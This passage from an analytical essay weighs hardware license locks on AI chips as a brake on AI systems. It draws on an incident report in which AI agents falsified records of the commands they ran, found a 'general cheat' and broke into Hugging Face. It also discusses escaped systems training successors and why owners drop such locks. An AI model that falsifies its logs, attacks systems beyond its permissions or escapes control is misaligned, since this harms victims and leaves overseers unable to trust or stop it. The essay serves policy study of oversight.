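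The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined, or about 7%, contained entries that recorded a different command from the one that had run. All the cases that the investigators found were small and obvious tests, and setting up the deception left visible traces. METR saw no sign that agents had managed to rewrite earlier records by 13 July, but OpenAI reports that the agents compromised more of its infrastructure after that date.

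Licensing schemes need such records if they renew a license only after reviewing how the chip was used. If the AI system can write to the records, a renewal is weak evidence that the chip was used as permitted. A record kept by a separate component, such as flexHEG's guarantee processor, would be more trustworthy. It could accurately report how much computing a chip had done, but it would not reveal that the agents had used that computing to attack another company.

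### What can happen in one license period

About two and a half days passed between the first message on the agents' main board and the start of the attack. If OpenAI's chips had run on seven-day licenses with none in reserve, and the board was equally likely to appear at any point in the week, the chance of a license expiring before the attack began would have been about 36%. Daily licenses would have needed renewal at least twice in that time. But even a daily license could easily have outlasted the four hours in which the agents found their general cheat.

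As with a dead-man switch, an expiring license would have stopped them only if someone had refused to renew it. A shorter license period gives the key holder more chances to refuse, but it doesn't provide any additional reason to do so.

The end of the attack suggests what a refusal might have achieved. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including all the main coordinators METR identified, stopped at the same moment. The investigators do not know why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, though METR thinks the lack of useful results also contributed. By then the agents had broken in, and a lapse in their permission to run would not have recovered any data they had taken.

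### The case for a partial brake

Proponents can accept most of this and still want the locks. Aarne and Petrie expect small amounts of unregistered computing to escape any scheme, but they think a scheme could still govern the most powerful models, which they regard as the main source of danger. Better methods will let small clusters do more, but they will also help the owners of large clusters, who would stay ahead and could use their stronger systems for defence.

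Limited hardware would also slow an escaped system that tried to train a more capable successor. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 100,000 chips about two weeks at full speed. The same run would take more than five months on the 8,000 unlocked chips that could run 1,000 copies of a model, and the copies would have to stop their other work during the run. The delay might give people time to find the machines and disconnect them.

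An imperfect lock can strengthen the incentive to defer. In the off-switch example, acting without asking was worth 4. If a lock stopped three out of four such attempts, each attempt would be worth only 1 on average, and the robot would do better to wait unless the human gave the wrong answer more than 58% of the time. This holds only for a system that is trying to benefit people, because the lock would only make a system with other aims succeed less often.

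Aarne and Petrie also suggest that chips could require developers to use a certain amount of computing to supervise each model they run, so that none could gain an advantage by supervising less. This rule does not rely on stopping anything. The supervision might catch what a key holder would miss, although METR's trouble with its AI reviewers suggests that a fixed amount of computing would not guarantee good judgement.

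The argument that dependence would partly restrain an autonomous AI system is strongest for harms that need scale or time, such as training a successor or running millions of copies. It is much weaker for a break-in, which in July took hundreds of agents less than a day once they had found a way to begin.

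## Will the people who pay for the dependence keep it?

People can get rid of a lock without defeating it. A chip maker can leave it out of the next model, a legislature can repeal the rule that requires it, an operator can buy chips without it, and an AI developer can let software grant the approvals that people used to grant.

Data-centre operators, chip makers, states and AI developers all have reasons to drop the dependence. Operators lose income whenever their chips stop. Chip makers have to build and support a function that most customers would rather not have. Petrie warns that chip makers may put low cost and few disruptions ahead of security, and so wants outside auditors to review the design. States tend to prefer limits on other countries' chips to limits on their own. AI developers mainly lose time, because a competitor without the dependence can keep training while they wait.

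### When keeping it pays

A party has reason to keep the dependence as long as

cost of renewals + expected cost of false stops < value of the access it secures + expected penalty for removal.

A false stop is a halt the key holder did not intend, caused for example by a broken server or a clerical error. The access could be to chips, customers or a rival's cooperation. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it.

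Rental prices give an idea of the cost of a false stop. In mid-October 2026 an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An operator with 100,000 chips that earn a more cautious $2 an hour would lose

100,000 × $2 × 24 = $4.8 million

in a day's stoppage. At $2.74 an hour, it would lose about $6.6 million.

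These are large sums, but at $2 an hour the same chips earn about $1.75 billion a year, so a day's stoppage costs less than 0.3% of annual revenue. If the license secured even 1% of the operator's revenue, perhaps by letting it serve customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude, that would cover about three and a half days of false stops a year. An operator that expects the key holder to be reliable and to keep renewing the license has little reason to remove the lock.

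A deliberate stop is far more expensive. A six-month pause would cost the same operator about $876 million in rent, or $4.8 million a day. The maximum penalty in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act is higher, at $20 million a day, but an operator that put its chance of paying below 24% would still expect to save money by defying an order to pause. A developer close to overtaking a rival might value the six months at much more than the rent, and would then defy the order even if it thought a penalty was more likely.

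Owners have the least incentive to remove the lock while the key holder renews every license, and the most when it first refuses. Years of compliance are therefore poor evidence that owners would accept a long stop.

### Stops that nobody intended

Expired certificates have already caused large-scale false stops. A certificate is a signed file that authenticates a key or a piece of software until a set date, so it works much like an operating license.

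At 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in software that the Swedish company Ericsson had supplied to O2, a British mobile network. The software failed, affecting all 25 million of O2's direct customers. The outage lasted almost 23 hours, according to *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the British regulator Ofcom. Engineers needed about 12 of those hours to find a fix that worked, and then had to restore service in stages to avoid overloading the network. The same fault affected people in more than 11 countries, including Japan (Daffron and Quantrill, *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage*, 2018).

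O2 could hardly have prevented this. Ericsson had written the certificate into the software without telling O2 about the risk, and O2's acceptance tests were not designed to find such a fault. Ofcom concluded that O2 had taken all appropriate steps. A data-centre operator could be in the same position if a chip maker's licensing code contained an expiry date the operator did not know about.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, caused its own false stop five months later. Firefox runs add-ons, small programs that extend the browser, only if Mozilla has signed them. Nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons relied on one intermediate certificate, which expired on 4 May 2019. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) describes the repair. The master key was in a secure device that Mozilla kept offline, so an engineer had to drive to it. The fix went out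 in less than nine hours, and most users had it 6 to 12 hours after that, but some people lost data.

Mozilla knew the certificate would expire and had already generated a replacement, according to *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019). But the teams that produced signatures believed the browser ignored expiry dates on signing certificates, while the browser teams may not have realised that it still checked this one. A chip-licensing system would involve a regulator, a chip maker, cloud companies and their customers, who would have even more chances to misunderstand one another.

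Firefox checks each user's add-ons about once a day, at different times, so the failure spread gradually. One of Mozilla's first steps was to send out a change that suspended the checks, which protected users whose add-ons still worked. This was sensible for a browser, but if a regulator suspended checks during a licensing failure, every chip would run without a license until the checks resumed, including the chips the regulator had meant to stop.

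Mozilla restored the checks once it had a fix. It had made signing compulsory in 2015 after serious trouble with malicious add-ons, and it still wanted that protection. Ofcom told networks to ask suppliers how they manage certificates, but didn't tell them to stop using certificates. Both cases suggest that an organisation will put up with an expensive false stop if the safeguard protects its own business. They are weaker evidence about a chip lock, because the operator would bear the cost of a false stop while other people got most of the lock's benefit.

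### A license that customers did not want

Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cited as an existing example of paid hardware licensing, appears to have ended. Intel archived the project's public code in November 2025, and *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* (Tom's Hardware) relays a report that Intel is discontinuing the scheme. *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* (HotHardware) adds that two generations of Intel's server processors supported the feature, but the next generation, Xeon 6, does not.

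TechRadar attributes the failure to buyers expecting to use everything in a processor they have paid for. Intel had tried something similar about 15 years earlier, selling codes that unlocked extra functions on a cheap desktop processor. Reviewers and enthusiasts reacted angrily, and Intel soon dropped the scheme.

On the cost condition, On Demand offered customers very little. The license only unlocked circuits they already owned, and they could buy other processors without it. A safety license could survive the same dislike if every leading chip had one or if buyers could not get the chips any other way. Intel's experience is mainly evidence against chip makers keeping such a lock voluntarily.

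### How far Chinese buyers have moved

Buyers can also avoid an American lock by choosing chips from another country, and buyers in China have largely done so already, for other reasons. Nvidia's Jensen Huang says the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls. Its share has since fallen, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by Tom's Hardware for 2025 and by TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) for the first half of 2026.

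| Period | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 55% | Nearly 20% |
| January to June 2026 | 34% | 28% |

Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

Chinese companies moved away from Nvidia even though its chips had no lock. American controls first stalled sales of its H200 chip. By the time President Trump agreed to allow them, Beijing had begun encouraging companies to buy domestic chips, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Chinese companies also need approval to import the Nvidia chips that American rules permit (China Money Network, *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls*, 2026). The market research firm Counterpoint Research mentions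 reports that the authorities barred ByteDance, TikTok's owner, from using additional Nvidia chips in new data centres.

The domestic chips are not yet equal replacements. Counterpoint puts Huawei's 910C at about 76% of the H200's overall processing performance, and the H200 is two generations old. Chinese suppliers have more than half of their home market, but Nvidia still dominates frontier model training there, according to Li (2026) in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

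Supply limits Huawei too. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as Huawei, and that the gap will narrow to 11 times by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, which would give it about as much memory as Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates that it would produce only about 11% as much computing power.

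A lock on American chips would therefore still restrict the largest Chinese training runs for some years, as long as China kept buying the chips. But it would cover a shrinking part of the market and give the Chinese government another reason to tell companies to buy elsewhere. As Huawei's chips improve, Chinese buyers gain less from access to Nvidia's, but a false stop would do them just as much harm.

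### AI companies need people for less of the work

Ordinary dependence on people is already shrinking inside the AI companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The company based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

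Google DeepMind has moved less far by its own measure. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that in October 2026 about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a human to steer them or contribute. The two figures are not directly comparable, because leading a research project is different from completing a code change. But even at DeepMind, about one change in eight needed no such help.

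As AI systems take over more of the work and finish it faster, waiting for a required human approval takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose an experiment takes a team ten days and must wait one hour for approval. The wait is about 0.4% of the total time. If AI agents do the same work in ten hours, the wait rises to 9%, and if they do it in one hour, it is half. A company that didn't mind the wait before would then have a strong reason to automate the approval. Many users of coding agents have already done something similar by turning off permission requests.

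The approval also becomes more important as AI systems write more of the code. When people write most of it, they can stop a project by stopping work. Once AI systems do, a required approval may be one of the few points where the project still needs a person. The cost of keeping the dependence therefore rises along with its value for safety, but the company bears the cost directly and shares the safety benefit with everyone else.

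### Bacteria with a built-in need

Biologists have measured how often living things escape a dependence that people engineered into them. In 2015 two teams altered *E. coli* bacteria to need a synthetic amino acid, a protein building block that the cells could not make or find in nature. Without it, essential proteins failed and the cells died, unless a mutation removed the need.

Mandell and colleagues, in *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, redesigned essential enzymes in this way. They detected no escapes in their best strain, with a test that could detect about two per trillion cells. Rovner and colleagues, in *Recoded organisms engineered to depend on synthetic amino acids*, made three essential genes depend on the nutrient and found no survivors among roughly 100 billion cells.

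Strains with only one such dependence escaped far more often, because a single mutation could be enough. If one cell in a million escaped each dependence, and the escapes were independent, only one in 10<sup>18</sup> would escape all three. But some mutations can undo several dependences at once, so Rovner and colleagues also deleted genes that made such mutations possible.

The case for requiring several separate inputs from people rests on the same arithmetic, but the comparison fails because mutations are random, whereas an owner or an AI system can deliberately search for a weakness. A company's managers could also remove three of these requirements in one decision, as easily as removing one. And the biologists had nothing to gain from their bacteria escaping, while the people in charge of AI chips may gain a great deal from removing the requirements.

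### Access, theft and insurance

Market access is the strongest commercial reason to keep a lock. Chip makers might accept licensing in return for the export exemptions that RAND discussed. Petrie suggests that owners of existing chips could have to install the licensing firmware to keep their warranty, or to keep a presumption that American officials will approve their future purchases.

Nvidia already uses this kind of pressure to spread Fleet Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region must join the programme to become official partners. Such pressure works only while the seller has something buyers cannot easily get elsewhere. And if a government relaxes its export controls, as Washington did for the H200, buyers may no longer need the lock to get the chips.

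Protection against theft is worth less. Suppose an operator owns 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each, or $300 million, and expects to lose 0.1% of them to theft each year. A lock that deterred every theft by making stolen chips worthless would save $300,000 a year. If the lock wrongly stopped the chips for one day, the operator would lose $480,000 in rent.

Insurers could change this calculation. Companies that sell cover against cyberattacks commonly ask customers to use safeguards such as a second proof of identity at login. They could ask for locked chips in the same way, or offer to pay for income lost in false stops. At $2 an hour per chip, a failure that stopped a million chips for a day would cost $48 million, which large insurers could afford. They would be less likely to cover stops ordered by a regulator, which owners have most reason to fear.

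### Law and agreements between rivals

A law that requires every company to keep the lock can make it tolerable, because no company then falls behind its competitors by keeping it. Such a law is only as strong as the chance of catching companies that ignore it. Ansari finds that AI rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers to report their own computing, with no independent technical way to check the figures. The Chip Security Act would be a step towards such checks, as it would require companies to report signs of tampering.

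Laws also change faster than chips wear out. The American executive order that required developers to report large training runs lasted about 15 months, from October 2023 to January 2025. A chip maker that expects the next government to abolish a requirement has little reason to spend years designing hardware for it.

Under an agreement between rivals, each side keeps its own lock because it wants the other to do the same. Suppose, with invented values, that each of two states gains 10 points a month from its rival's limit and could gain 6 points a month by exceeding its own. While both comply, each gets 10. A state that secretly removes its locks gets 16 until the other notices and does likewise, after which both get 6. Over a five-year agreement, a state that complies throughout earns 600 points. One whose cheating goes unnoticed for *t* months earns

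16*t* + 6(60 − *t*) = 360 + 10*t*,

which is more than 600 only if *t* exceeds 24. Cheating therefore pays only if the rival takes more than two years to discover it.

Faster AI progress would shorten that time. If a secret six-month lead let a state build systems that kept it permanently ahead, the threat of losing its rival's cooperation afterwards would no longer deter it. Inspectors would then have to detect removal within weeks. But the metering and enforcement hardware that such an agreement would need most is among the least mature, according to Ansari.
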